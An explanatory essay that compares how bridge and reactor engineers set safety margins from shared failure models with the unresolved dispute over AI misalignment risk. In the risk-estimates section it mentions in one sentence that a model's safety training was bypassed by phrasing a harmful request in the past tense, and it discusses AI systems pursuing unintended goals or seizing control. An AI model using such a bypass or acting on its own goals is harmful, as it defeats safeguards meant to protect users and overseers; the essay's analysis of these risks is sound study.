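# Engineering safety margins, agreed failure models and the dispute over AI risk

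## The claim that every builder wants safety

Engineers design bridges, aircraft and nuclear reactors with a safety margin, which is the gap between the conditions they expect and the point of failure. They set the size of this margin using a shared account of how the design can fail, based on physics and records of past failures. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have no such account for misalignment, the failure that worries many researchers most. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend. Some AI researchers think it could be catastrophic, while others consider it a fantasy. The dispute matters most for frontier developers, the organisations that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

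A common reply is that the dispute makes little practical difference, because every builder wants safety anyway. On this view, nobody profits from a machine that injures customers or wrecks its owner's business. Safety is part of making a product work, so companies will pay for it out of self-interest, whatever they think of their critics.

### The turbojet comparison

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has defended this position for a decade. In Paris in June 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he said that people would still be able to switch off the data centre where an AI system ran, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Taylor, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, 2023). He compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking how to make a turbojet safe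 in 1930, when no working turbojet existed. Engineers later built turbojets and eventually made them extremely reliable.

LeCun developed the comparison in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from the same year. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, he argued, but designing a reliable one takes "real talent and real expertise". Airliners became safe through decades of fine tuning, and no sane company would have flown a thousand people across the Atlantic on an untested jet. He expected the same patience from AI developers. He proposed hard-wiring objectives into the system so that it cannot produce outputs that violate them, and compared choosing those objectives to writing laws for people. He also conceded that nobody yet had a good design for a superintelligent system, one that outperforms people generally, so work on making one safe had hardly begun.

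The comparison is a fair answer to one kind of pessimism, since an engineer's inability in 1930 to say how a turbojet would be safe was poor evidence that it never could be. But TIME's editors added a note to the interview saying that the trial and error behind modern air safety killed thousands of passengers. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but the computer scientist Boaz Barak notes in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, an essay from January 2025, that it took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre roughly a hundredfold. He expects AI to move from the equivalent of bicycles to the equivalent of spaceships in about a decade.

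Aviation could learn slowly because the industry survived even terrible crashes and investigators could examine the wreckage. LeCun's argument holds only if AI failures are also survivable and can be investigated. In May 2026 he still called fears of human extinction wrong, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).

### Who bears the harm

The behaviour of users also supports the claim. If flying became so dangerous that the risk outweighed the value of the trip, people would stop flying and airlines would stop buying aircraft. If the risk stayed below that level, people would fly and some would die, but travellers as a whole would still benefit. Aeroplanes would not make the world much worse in either case. The more unsafe a technology is, the less reason anyone has to build or use it, which tends to limit the harm it does.

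This reasoning holds only if failures mainly harm users. A collapsing bridge kills the people on it, and drivers who distrust a bridge can take another road. A virus that escapes from a laboratory infects people who had no part in the research and no chance to decline the risk. Economists would call the second case a negative externality. Here, "external harm" means harm from a failure that falls on people other than the builder and its users. When external harm is large, a technology can stay attractive to its users while it endangers everyone else.

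Even then, a technology does lasting damage on a large scale only if its users gain a great deal and risk little themselves, and if it becomes safer only slowly. Otherwise builders, who usually have at least some reason to reduce accidents, will eventually fix the problem. Nuclear weapons come close to meeting all these conditions. During the Cold War, the United States kept bombers with nuclear weapons in the air, accepting a risk of accidents in exchange for readiness. One crashed in Greenland in 1968, without a nuclear explosion. Denmark, which governed Greenland, had good reason to want fewer such flights but no power to make them safer. The United States also wanted fewer accidents and came to rely on missiles and submarines instead, but for years it had weighed safety against deterrence.

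AI produces both kinds of harm. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a case in which the market does much of the work. One company supplies a language model to several competing firms, for instance travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

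cost = a + b / n^β

where n is the effective number of examples used to train the model for safety, a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b sets how expensive the errors are, and β sets how quickly more training removes them. With β at one half, for example, four times as much safety training halves the cost of errors. A firm that knows the curve can work out what further training is worth and buy the right amount.

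In this model, competition generally pushes the firms that use the system to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. The supplier may spend too little, because it does not collect the full value of the safety it creates. Tsoy analyses only lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks. The model therefore supports the claim for toxic language or unqualified advice, where errors are frequent enough to trace a curve, but does not address large-scale misalignment.

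The incentive is weaker still when AI harms someone other than the developer or its customers, because the developer may lose little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, including people depicted in sexual images generated without their consent.

The worst outcomes that people attribute to misalignment are unusual because they would harm the builder as well as outsiders. Taylor quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who in 2023 described the bad case as "lights-out for all of us". Developers who believe this have the strongest possible motive to be careful, but those who value their lives just as much and think the scenario absurd have no such motive.

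### The argument in four premises

Set out step by step, the claim that builders will supply safety on their own runs as follows:

1. A builder suffers when its system fails.
2. It therefore wants to prevent failure.
3. It can tell what would fail and what would prevent it.
4. Its rivals judge likewise.

If all four hold, builders make their systems safe without needing their rivals to promise restraint, because each would take the same precautions if it were alone in the market.

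A builder will want safety less if most of the damage from a failure falls on others. Even if every builder would suffer and wants to prevent failure, the argument still depends on builders knowing which precautions work. A company may sincerely want a safe product and spend its money on the wrong protection. If its rivals consider a costly precaution pointless, they will skip it and may gain ground in a race to release the next system.

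Barak considers a version of the same argument, that AI safety will "take care of itself" as people put AI to more critical uses. He grants it some truth, since a system that acts on a user's behalf is of little use if the user cannot rely on it. But he rejects the conclusion because markets and institutions adapt slowly while AI changes fast, and because AI safety has no single outcome to count, such as safe landings in aviation. An AI system can go wrong in as many ways as people can use intelligence. More time would not fully answer this second objection, which is about whether a builder can tell what would fail.

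### Why bridges are the easy case

A failure mode is a specific way a system can stop working as required or cause harm. A cable can snap, a steel plate can buckle, or a flood can wash the ground from under a pier. Bridge builders share a failure model, which consists of a list of these modes together with rules, data and a target for acceptable risk. Two competing construction firms will therefore check a design for much the same faults, and neither has to trust the other's good intentions or convince it that a fault such as buckling can occur.

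The psychologist Steven Pinker used bridges to argue that AI needs no special concern about safety. In a June 2020 debate hosted by the Future of Life Institute, he quoted a remark by his opponent, the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "No one talks about building bridges that don't fall down." They just talk about building bridges. Likewise, Pinker said, AI that avoids idiotic behaviour is simply AI, without extra safeguards.

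Russell thinks the ordinary way of building AI contains a failure mode that good sense alone will not remove. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes his technical statement of it. When a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k < n of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, because nothing in the objective constrains them. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them.

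Suppose, for example, that an AI system controls the gates of a dam and has the objective of keeping the water behind it at a fixed level. The objective does not include preventing floods in the town downstream, so after heavy rain the system opens the gates to hold the level and floods the town. The system has no malice or wish for power. It is misaligned because its designers failed to specify something they wanted.

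Pinker raised the dam example himself, as a scenario too silly to worry about. He argued that real artefacts have more than one goal, and that a car has brakes, a steering wheel and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. He added that no sensible engineer would put a system in charge of a dam without testing the system first. LeCun had made a similar argument in the Facebook post to which Muehlhauser was replying. He wrote that an AI takeover would require "many stupid engineering mistakes", which he compared to building a 1,000-horsepower car with no brakes.

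Russell answered that adding goals reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Any list of goals amounts to one ranking of possible futures, and a list of a thousand goals may omit a million others. People rarely mention the colour of the sky, for example, yet many would object if a machine turned it orange. Russell doubted that testing would catch such omissions. He cited Intel's Pentium chip, whose arithmetic circuits gave wrong answers in some cases even though the company had tested them with billions of examples.

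Pinker reasonably replied that the complexity that makes failures hard to foresee should also make it hard to build a machine able to outwit everyone. He added that in the scenarios, the machine's plans usually go perfectly while its designers blunder. Russell's argument shows that a powerful optimiser with an incomplete objective can fail in this way, but not how often or how badly real systems would.

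The exchange is useful because the two men agreed on so much. Pinker endorsed the engineer's habit of testing a system and trying to anticipate its failure modes. Russell said he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because he expected early warnings and a response to them. They disagreed about which failures engineers should try to anticipate. Russell thought a safety culture consists of people naming failure modes before anyone builds the system, as when a nuclear engineer asks what happens if molten sodium coolant meets the water on the turbine side. Pinker considered the AI scenarios too far-fetched to count as ordinary safety engineering.

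### Wanting safety and agreeing on the threat

The same thing happens in households. Two parents want their children to be safe at night. One worries about burglars and wants the front door locked and the key kept upstairs. The other worries about fire and wants a door that anyone can open from inside without a key. Neither doubts that the other loves the children, but each thinks the other's precaution makes the house more dangerous. Appealing to their shared concern won't settle the disagreement. Figures on local fires and burglaries might settle it, as might a lock that stops intruders but opens from inside without a key.

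AI researchers face a similar conflict. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, has different aims depending on where researchers think the danger comes from, and that these aims trade off against one another. A researcher who fears that a highly competent system will seize control has different priorities from one concerned with harm to society, which can also come from systems that are bad at their tasks.

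Builders differ in their risk estimates, meaning the probability each assigns to a given failure. Suppose that two companies would each lose $100 billion from the same failure. Removing the risk is worth up to $1 billion to a company that puts the probability at 1 in 100, but only up to $100,000 to one that puts it at 1 in a million. The two companies will therefore build very different things even though they want safety equally.

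Measurement keeps such estimates fairly close together for a bridge, but AI experts have much less to constrain theirs. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, some respondents thought that an AI system pursuing its own goals could bring rapid catastrophe, while others found the risk implausible with current designs. One remarked that "we have no unified theory" for understanding or mitigating the way such goals emerge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical thresholds for reliability, whereas computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Tests before release also cannot anticipate every failure mode. For example, researchers have got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful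 request in the past tense.

The challenge to the four-premise argument could therefore hold even if every builder sincerely wants safety. A bridge company that dismissed buckling would have to explain away a large body of tests and collapses. Frontier AI developers have no agreed failure rate for catastrophic misalignment, so a developer that fears it cannot cite one against a rival that dismisses it.

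## What a safety margin measures in a bridge code

Bridge designers work to a code, a published set of rules on which failures to check for and how much spare strength to provide against each. *Aspects of Structural Safety* (Köhler, 2021), a course text for engineering students in Norway, quotes an international standard that defines structural safety as the ability to avoid certain failures "with a specified level of reliability, during a specified period of time". This definition allows some risk of failure, so code writers have to say how much and give designers a way to check that a bridge stays within that limit.

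### Load, strength and the limit state

A load is anything that pushes, pulls or weighs on a structure, such as trucks, wind or the structure's own weight. Strength is the greatest load that a part can carry before it fails. The boundary between working and failing is called a limit state, and engineers express it as a function of things they can measure. In the simplest case

g = R − S

where R is the strength and S is the load. The part holds while g is positive and fails when g drops below zero. Some limit states mark collapse, and others mark loss of use, as when a deck sags too far for traffic.

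The safety factor is the ratio of a structure's strength to its expected load. A beam that can carry 200 tonnes and has an expected load of 100 tonnes has a safety factor of 2. Its safety margin is 100 tonnes.

A single safety factor applies equally to all loads, although engineers know the weight of a concrete deck far better than the weight of the heaviest truck that will ever cross it. Modern codes therefore use partial factors, with a separate one for each type of load and each material. The designer multiplies each load by its factor, reduces the strength by another, and checks that the reduced strength is enough to carry the increased loads. In the American code, the factor for truck loads is 1.75.

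### The reliability index

Real loads and strengths vary. Two beams from the same mill differ slightly, and no two years bring the same traffic. The usual measure of this scatter is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a value from the average. The reliability index, written β, compares the average gap between strength and load with the scatter in that gap. If strength and load are independent and both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then

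β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²)

where σ_R and σ_S are the standard deviations of strength and load. The normal curve then converts β into a probability that the load exceeds the strength.

A beam might have a mean strength of 200 and a mean load of 100, each with a standard deviation of 20. The gap between strength and load then has a standard deviation of √(400 + 400), or 28.28, so the index is 100 / 28.28 = 3.54. If the load is less predictable, with a standard deviation of 40, the gap's standard deviation rises to 44.72 and the index falls to 2.24.

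| | Steadier load | More variable load |
|---|---|---|
| Mean strength | 200 | 200 |
| Mean load | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation of strength | 20 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of load | 20 | 40 |
| Safety factor | 2 | 2 |
| Reliability index | 3.54 | 2.24 |
| Probability of failure | about 0.0002 | about 0.013 |
| Mean strength needed for an index of 3.8 | about 207 | about 270 |

Both beams have a safety factor of 2, but the second is about 60 times more likely to fail, so an engineer can tell very little about a part's safety from its safety factor alone. To reach an index of 3.8, the first beam needs a safety factor of about 2.1 and the second needs 2.7.

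Because the index depends on uncertainty, a measurement can change it while the bridge stays the same. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) gives the example of an inspector who measures a fatigue crack in a steel structure in its tenth year. The index rises at first because the engineers know more about the crack. In later years it falls below the original forecast, since the crack was somewhat worse than they had hoped.

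### How code writers turn a target into factors

Few designers calculate a reliability index for each beam. Instead, code writers choose a target index in advance and look for partial factors that will bring ordinary designs close to it. This process is called calibration.

EN 1990, the Eurocode that sets the basis of structural design in Europe, has a standard target reliability index of 3.8 over a working life of 50 years, which corresponds to a failure probability of roughly 1 in 14,000. The target rises to 4.3 where a collapse would have severe consequences and drops to 3.3 where it would matter less. Each target is tied to a period because a structure is more likely to fail over 50 years than over one.

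Vrouwenvelder sets out a simple way to get from such a target to the factors. For each variable, the code writer calculates a design value:

design value = μ × (1 − αβV)

Here μ is the mean, β is the target index, V is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and α is a number between −1 and 1 that reflects how much the variable contributes to the total uncertainty. For loads, α is negative, which puts the design value above the mean.

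In the first column of the table, strength and load contribute equally, so α is 0.71 for strength and −0.71 for load. With a target index of 3.8, the design strength is about 146 and the design load is about 154. The beam fails the check because the design load exceeds the design strength. This is the correct result, since the beam's index is 3.54, below the target.

Each partial factor is the ratio between one of these design values and the figure that designers normally look up. For a material, that figure is usually the strength that about 95% of specimens exceed, which is 167 here. Dividing it by the design strength of 146 gives a material factor of 1.14. For the load, this simple method uses the mean of 100, so the design load of 154 gives a load factor of 1.54. A designer who applies both factors will meet the target without calculating the index.

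One set of factors has to serve thousands of different structures, so it cannot fit each of them exactly. Code writers may take a large sample of structures, calculate the index for each under different trial sets of factors, and choose the set that minimises the squared distances from the target. *Practical Bridge Code Calibration* (1979) describes how the team behind the bridge code of Ontario, Canada, set some factors by judgement and used reliability analysis wherever feasible. The team then checked the result by redesigning 20 existing bridges under the new rules.

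### Where the American numbers came from

The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) publishes the main US bridge code. The engineer Andrzej Nowak led the calibration of its modern version, which applies separate factors to load and strength. His target reliability index was 3.5, equivalent to a failure probability of about 1 in 4,300. He based this target on how bridges built to the older code had performed, as *Reliability-based design of corrugated web steel girders in shear* recounts, not on a theory of how much risk the public ought to bear. He aimed to keep roughly the level of safety that people already accepted and make it more even across bridge types.

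The factors rest on less load data than their precision might suggest. Ghosn, Moses and Sivakumar, who developed methods for using newer traffic records, note that the standard American design load is based on trucks recorded in Ontario in 1975. Engineers used that sample to estimate the heaviest loading expected in 75 years. They also needed to know how often two heavy trucks cross side by side, since the pair may load a girder more than any single truck. Nowak assumed that one in 15 heavy trucks has another beside it, and that the two weigh the same in one of every 30 such cases.

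Strength data come from tests on materials, laboratory tests on whole components, and computer simulations, and they also become outdated. Nowak and Iatsko (2017), in *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications*, revisited the original calibration because its statistics dated from the 1970s and early 1980s, and recommended new factors for both load and strength.

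The calibration was also narrow. According to Aspire's *Calibration of Rating Factors for Segmental Bridges*, it covered the strength of girder bridges under traffic, its dynamic effects and three kinds of permanent weight. It left out spans longer than about 60 metres. Later researchers extended the method to other designs, including bridges assembled from concrete segments.

### The four parts of a failure model

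Each step of this work uses all four parts of a failure model. Engineers need a list of failure modes, because they cannot write a limit state for a failure they have not identified. They need a rule that links each mode to quantities they can measure, as g = R − S does for a beam. They need data on those quantities to calculate the means and standard deviations that go into the formula. And they need a target for acceptable risk, because an index of 3.54 meets a target of 3.5 but not one of 3.8.

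Engineers can use a model of this kind to work through a disagreement. If one engineer thinks Nowak underestimated how often heavy trucks travel side by side, she can count them with sensors in the road. She and her colleagues may still argue about the right frequency, but they can all recalculate the index and see whether the difference matters.

The target is the part with the weakest technical basis. In theory, code writers could set it by minimising the cost of building plus the expected cost of failure, with limits to protect human life. The target would then be higher wherever extra safety is cheap. Vrouwenvelder points out that the Eurocode targets do not account for the cost of extra safety, and that the code does not make clear whether economics or human safety determines them. He calls this an unsolved problem among code writers. Engineers nonetheless use the same targets, so they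 can judge a design by the same standard.

### Why the probabilities are nominal

An index of 3.5 corresponds to a failure probability of about one in 4,300 for a girder. Engineers call this probability nominal, meaning that it is useful for comparing designs but does not predict how often real structures will collapse.

One reason is that very small probabilities depend on rare extremes, and there is little data on those. The worked example assumed that strength and load follow the normal curve. If they instead follow the lognormal curve, which has a longer tail of high values, the same means and standard deviations give an index of about 3.2 and a failure probability of about 0.0007. That is more than three times the earlier figure, and a modest set of measurements might fit both curves equally well. Vrouwenvelder accepts that data are usually too scarce to treat these numbers as observed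 frequencies. He treats them as degrees of belief, which engineers revise as they learn more.

The more serious objection is that most bridge failures have causes outside the calculation. *Analysis of Recent Bridge Failures in the United States* (Kumalasari Wardhana and Fabian Hadipriono, 2003) counted 503 failures between 1989 and 2000. Water caused 266 of them, mainly through floods and scour (the washing away of the riverbed around a foundation by a current). Collisions by trucks, trains, ships or other objects caused another 59. Overloading, which is closest to the failure Nowak calibrated against, caused only 44.

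These counts show that a girder's index describes only a small part of the risk to the whole bridge. An owner who wanted to prevent collapses in those years would have done better to examine the foundations than to add steel to the girders. The counts do not show that the calibration failed, because girders with ample strength for traffic should rarely break under it, leaving other causes to make up most of the list. The severe floods of 1993 also raised the share due to water.

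Human error is even harder to include in the reliability calculation. Vrouwenvelder lists mistakes in design, materials and construction, along with misuse, poor maintenance and miscommunication. Engineers try to catch these problems through quality assurance, which means checking people's work. In 2014 he judged that a useful link between such checks and the calculation was still far off. Deliberate attacks fit the formula even less well, because it treats load as varying randomly, whereas an attacker looks for a load that exceeds the strength.

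Vrouwenvelder sorts hazards into those that engineers foresee and deal with, those that they know in principle but fail to recognise or choose to ignore, and those that nobody could foresee. Wind destroyed the Tay Bridge in 1879 and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940 in ways that their designers had not allowed for. Engineers sometimes defend generous margins as protection against such surprises. Vrouwenvelder thinks that wholly unknown hazards are very rare and that neglected ones matter more, and the worst American bridge disaster of recent years fits his view.

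### The Francis Scott Key Bridge

Early on 26 March 2024, the container ship Dali lost electrical power while leaving Baltimore, Maryland. It drifted into Pier 17 of the Francis Scott Key Bridge, and the main spans fell into the river, killing six highway workers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the blackout to a single loose wire. A label sleeve over the wire's tip had kept it from sliding fully into its socket. The ship struck with more than four times the sideways force that the pier could resist, according to NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025).

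The method that AASHTO published in 1991 for judging the risk of ship strikes has engineers estimate how often ships go off course for any reason. They do not have to foresee every cause, and no bridge engineer could be expected to foresee a misplaced label on a ship. The reasons vary widely. In earlier accidents the NTSB had blamed a sudden storm and a pilot impaired by prescription drugs, and its review of bridge strikes from 2002 to 2023 found that most had nothing to do with lost power or steering. An overall rate covers causes that nobody has listed, provided that they appear in the records about as often as they will occur in future.

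The formula, which appears in NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025), gives the annual frequency of collapse:

AF = N × PA × PG × PC × PF

- N is the number of ships a year that could strike the pier.
- PA is the probability that a ship goes off course.
- PG is the probability that a ship off course hits the pier.
- PC is the probability that the hit brings down the bridge.
- PF is an adjustment for anything that shields the pier, such as an artificial island.

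Engineers calculate this for each pier and each class of ship, then add up the results.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 4,000 ships pass each year and one in 10,000 goes off course, which makes 0.4 stray ships a year. If one in 20 of those hits a pier, and one hit in ten destroys the bridge, the annual frequency of collapse is 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.002, or one collapse in 500 years. Islands that stop nine out of ten stray ships would cut this to 0.0002. The owner can do little about the number of ships, but can calculate how much a barrier would reduce the risk.

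AASHTO sets the acceptable limit at 0.001 collapses a year for a typical bridge and 0.0001 for a critical one, such as the Key Bridge. After the bridge collapsed, the NTSB applied the formula to recent traffic, which included 3,775 passages by large ships in 2023. It got 0.002921, or about one collapse in 340 years, which is almost 30 times the limit. The two piers beside the shipping channel accounted for 98% of the risk.

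A single collapse cannot confirm an estimate of one in 340, because a bridge well within the limit could also collapse through bad luck. The size of the excess is more persuasive, because even if the investigators had overestimated each of the four terms other than the ship count by a factor of two, the true figure would be a sixteenth of theirs, still nearly twice the limit. The method was decades old when the bridge collapsed, so the owner could have done the same calculation beforehand.

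The bridge opened in 1977 under design rules that did not mention ship strikes, although its builders gave it some protection. In 1980 a container ship with about a tenth of the Dali's weight lost its steering and hit the same pier. The pier's fender stopped the ship but was wrecked, and the owner rebuilt it to the original design. That year another ship brought down part of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida, and the NTSB called for standards to protect piers. Eleven states and the Federal Highway Administration then paid for the research behind the 1991 method. Ship strikes became part of the shared model after a disaster had shown that they could bring down a bridge.

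The method became compulsory for new bridges on the national highway network, but AASHTO could only recommend it for older ones. Federal law lets the highway agency require an assessment of how much traffic a bridge can carry, but not of its risk from ship strikes. The Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the Key Bridge, never did the calculation. Inspectors rated the bridge satisfactory in 2021 and 2023, but they were looking for deterioration, and a pier in perfect condition could still be far too weak to stop a modern container ship.

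At a meeting of Baltimore's harbour safety committee in March 2006, ship pilots stressed the importance of protecting bridges. The representative of the Transportation Authority, which owned the Key Bridge, replied that the bridge could not withstand a strike by a large vessel, according to minutes that the NTSB reviewed. The topic stayed on the committee's agenda for years without result. The members had a named failure mode and a published formula, but nobody had a duty to apply the formula to the bridge, and the committee had no power to make anyone do so.

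In March 2025 the NTSB named 68 other bridges, with 30 owners, that predated the method and had no assessment based on recent ship traffic, and asked each owner to do the calculation. NTSB's *Summary of Bridge Owner Responses* lists 14 of the bridges as above the limit and 22 as below it by 25 November, with the owners of the other 32 still working on theirs. The agency did not verify the results. Those over the limit included both spans of the Bay Bridge, which the Maryland Transportation Authority also owns. In 2026 the Mackinac Bridge Authority announced in *Report confirms Mackinac Bridge below threshold risk of collapse* that its bridge in Michigan was also below the limit.

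More than half of the bridges had an answer within about eight months of the request, though the method had been available for more than 30 years. The owners needed a reason to start, but they did not first have to agree on whether ships can knock down bridges or how to measure the danger.

The US Coast Guard is legally required to review critical waterways at least every five years, but Schuler (2026), in *Coast Guard Key Bridge Inquiry Finds U.S. Ports Facing Growing Risks*, reported that 18 of its 41 port zones had no record of a completed review since 2015. The programme responsible was short of 57 staff, almost a third of the number it needed.

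## How reactor risk assessment turns failure rates into a probability

Reactor engineers in the early 1970s had no record of failures comparable to the hundreds of collapses that bridge engineers can study. About 50 large commercial reactors were running in the United States and none had melted its fuel, so engineers could not calculate the chance of a meltdown from past meltdowns. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, says the risks had to be "estimated, rather than measured".

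Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how often reactor accidents should happen. Whole reactors rarely fail, but pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates. PRA combines these rates with the frequency of events that can trigger an accident. Its best-known result is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of core damage accidents per reactor per year. Engineers measure operating experience in reactor-years, so ten reactors running for two years make 20 reactor-years.

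### From a power cut to a damaged core

Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the radioactive fragments inside it go on decaying. This heat drops quickly to a few per cent of the normal output and then declines slowly. Cooling systems have to carry it away, and if they all stop, the water around the fuel boils off and the core melts.

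A PRA begins with an initiating event, something that upsets normal running and forces a shutdown, such as a burst cooling pipe or a power cut. The analyst then draws an event tree, a diagram that runs forward from the initiating event and splits at each safeguard into a branch where it works and a branch where it fails. Multiplying the initiating event's frequency by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of the outcome at the end of that path.

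Consider a simplified plant with invented numbers. It loses grid power 0.04 times a year, or once in 25 years. It has two backup generators, either of which can run the cooling pumps, and each fails with probability 0.02. If both fail, the staff have a few hours to restore power from any source, and the probability that they do not manage it in time is 0.1. The path to core damage has a frequency of

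0.04 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0000016 per year

or 1.6 accidents per million reactor-years. Over a million reactor-years, the branches work out as follows:

- Grid power fails 40,000 times.
- At least one generator works in 39,984 of those cases, and both fail in the other 16.
- The staff restore power in time in 14.4 of the 16 cases, which leaves 1.6 with core damage.

To derive the figure of 0.02, the analyst draws a fault tree. The tree starts from a failure, here a generator that supplies no power, and works backwards to its causes. If any one cause is enough to produce the failure, the causes meet at an OR gate and she adds their probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small. If several causes must occur together, they meet at an AND gate and she multiplies their probabilities.

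Suppose that in 1,000 attempts the engine fails to start 12 times, the fuel supply fails 5 times and the switch connecting the generator to the pumps fails 3 times. The OR gate adds these to get 20 failures in 1,000, a probability of 0.02. An AND gate then combines the failures of the two generators, because the pumps lose power only if both generators fail.

A full assessment covers thousands of such paths, from many initiating events. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all paths that end in core damage.

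### When one cause disables both generators

Multiplying 0.02 by 0.02 is correct only if one generator's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. But a mechanic may fit the same wrong part to both, or a flood may reach the basement where both stand. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that a single event disables several safeguards meant to back each other up.

Suppose that 5% of generator failures disable both machines. The probability of a shared failure is then 5% of 0.02, or 0.001. The remaining 95%, or 0.019, are independent. The probability of losing both generators becomes

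0.001 + 0.019² = 0.001361

instead of 0.0004, and the core damage frequency rises from 1.6 to about 5.4 per million reactor-years. The table shows how the result changes with the shared fraction, and what a third generator would add if shared failures disabled all three.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Core damage per million reactor-years, two generators | With three generators |
|---|---|---|
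| 0% | 1.6 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 9.3 | 8.0 |

Adding a third generator cuts the risk of losing them all by a factor of 50 if failures are independent, but by only about a quarter if 5% of failures have a common cause. In the second case, the owner would do better to put one generator on higher ground or buy one from a different manufacturer.

An event missing from the tree can add more risk than any event in it. Suppose that once every 10,000 years a flood cuts the grid connection, submerges the generators and wrecks the roads that repair crews would use. That adds 100 accidents per million reactor-years to the 5.4 already counted. An analyst who overlooked the flood would report a total almost 20 times too low, even if all the arithmetic was correct.

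### Which inputs engineers measure

The inputs to the example differ a good deal in quality.

| Input | Value | Usual basis |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of grid power | 0.04 a year | Records of power cuts at many plants |
| Failure of one generator | 0.02 | Regular test starts, and real emergencies |
| Share of failures that disable both | 5% | A small number of recorded cases, plus judgment |
| Failure to restore power in time | 0.1 | Records of past repairs, plus judgment about the crew and the damage |
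| Causes that nobody has listed | None | No data |

The first two inputs are measured rates, though test starts in calm weather may be a poor guide to how a generator runs during a hurricane. Engineers have much less data on the common-cause share, because they install backups to make simultaneous failures rare. Yet common-cause failures account for almost three-quarters of the core damage frequency in the example, so most of the result depends on an input that engineers partly guess.

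### The Reactor Safety Study

The US government's first official assessment of reactor accidents, in 1957, dealt mainly with the damage they could cause. Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cost $7 billion, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

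In 1972 the commission began a full calculation under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Brookhaven did not want to take part. The sociologist John Downer (2013) recounts in *Disowning Fukushima* that the laboratory called it "charlatanism" to predict probabilities from so little data, and lost its place as contractor.

Rasmussen's team of 60 people took three years and spent about $4 million on the study. The NRC, which had taken over as regulator by the time they finished, published it as WASH-1400. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex system. They are looking for ways to adapt such methods to AI.

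The team estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one every 200 years in a country with 100 reactors. Its probabilities were uncertain by a factor of five either way, so the chance could be anywhere from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000. The team expected most melts to kill nobody. In a summary written for the public, it calculated that 100 reactors had about a one in a million chance per year of causing an accident that killed 1,000 people, roughly the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many.

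Rasmussen's team supplied every part of a failure model except the target for acceptable risk, which it left to "a broader segment of society". The team also conceded that it could not prove its list of accident paths was complete, though it thought it was unlikely to have missed any that would change the total much.

### The Lewis review

WASH-1400 drew so much criticism that in 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. They included earlier critics of the study as well as defenders. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound, since event trees and fault trees apply logic. They could not tell whether the study's estimate of one in 20,000 was too high or too low, because they found errors in both directions. Rasmussen's team had given operators little credit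 for improvising in an emergency, which made the estimate too high. It had also dealt inadequately with common-cause failure, which probably made the estimate too low. The reviewers were certain only that the study's margin of error, a factor of five, was too small.

One calculation shows what worried them. In an emergency, a boiling water reactor stops its chain reaction by driving control rods into the core, and Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. Measurements gave about one in 10,000 for a single rod. If rods fail independently, the probability for three is 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. If one in every 100 single failures takes the neighbouring rods with it, the probability is 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. The team had no data for choosing between these figures, so it multiplied them and took the square root:

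√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The ordinary average of the same two figures is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

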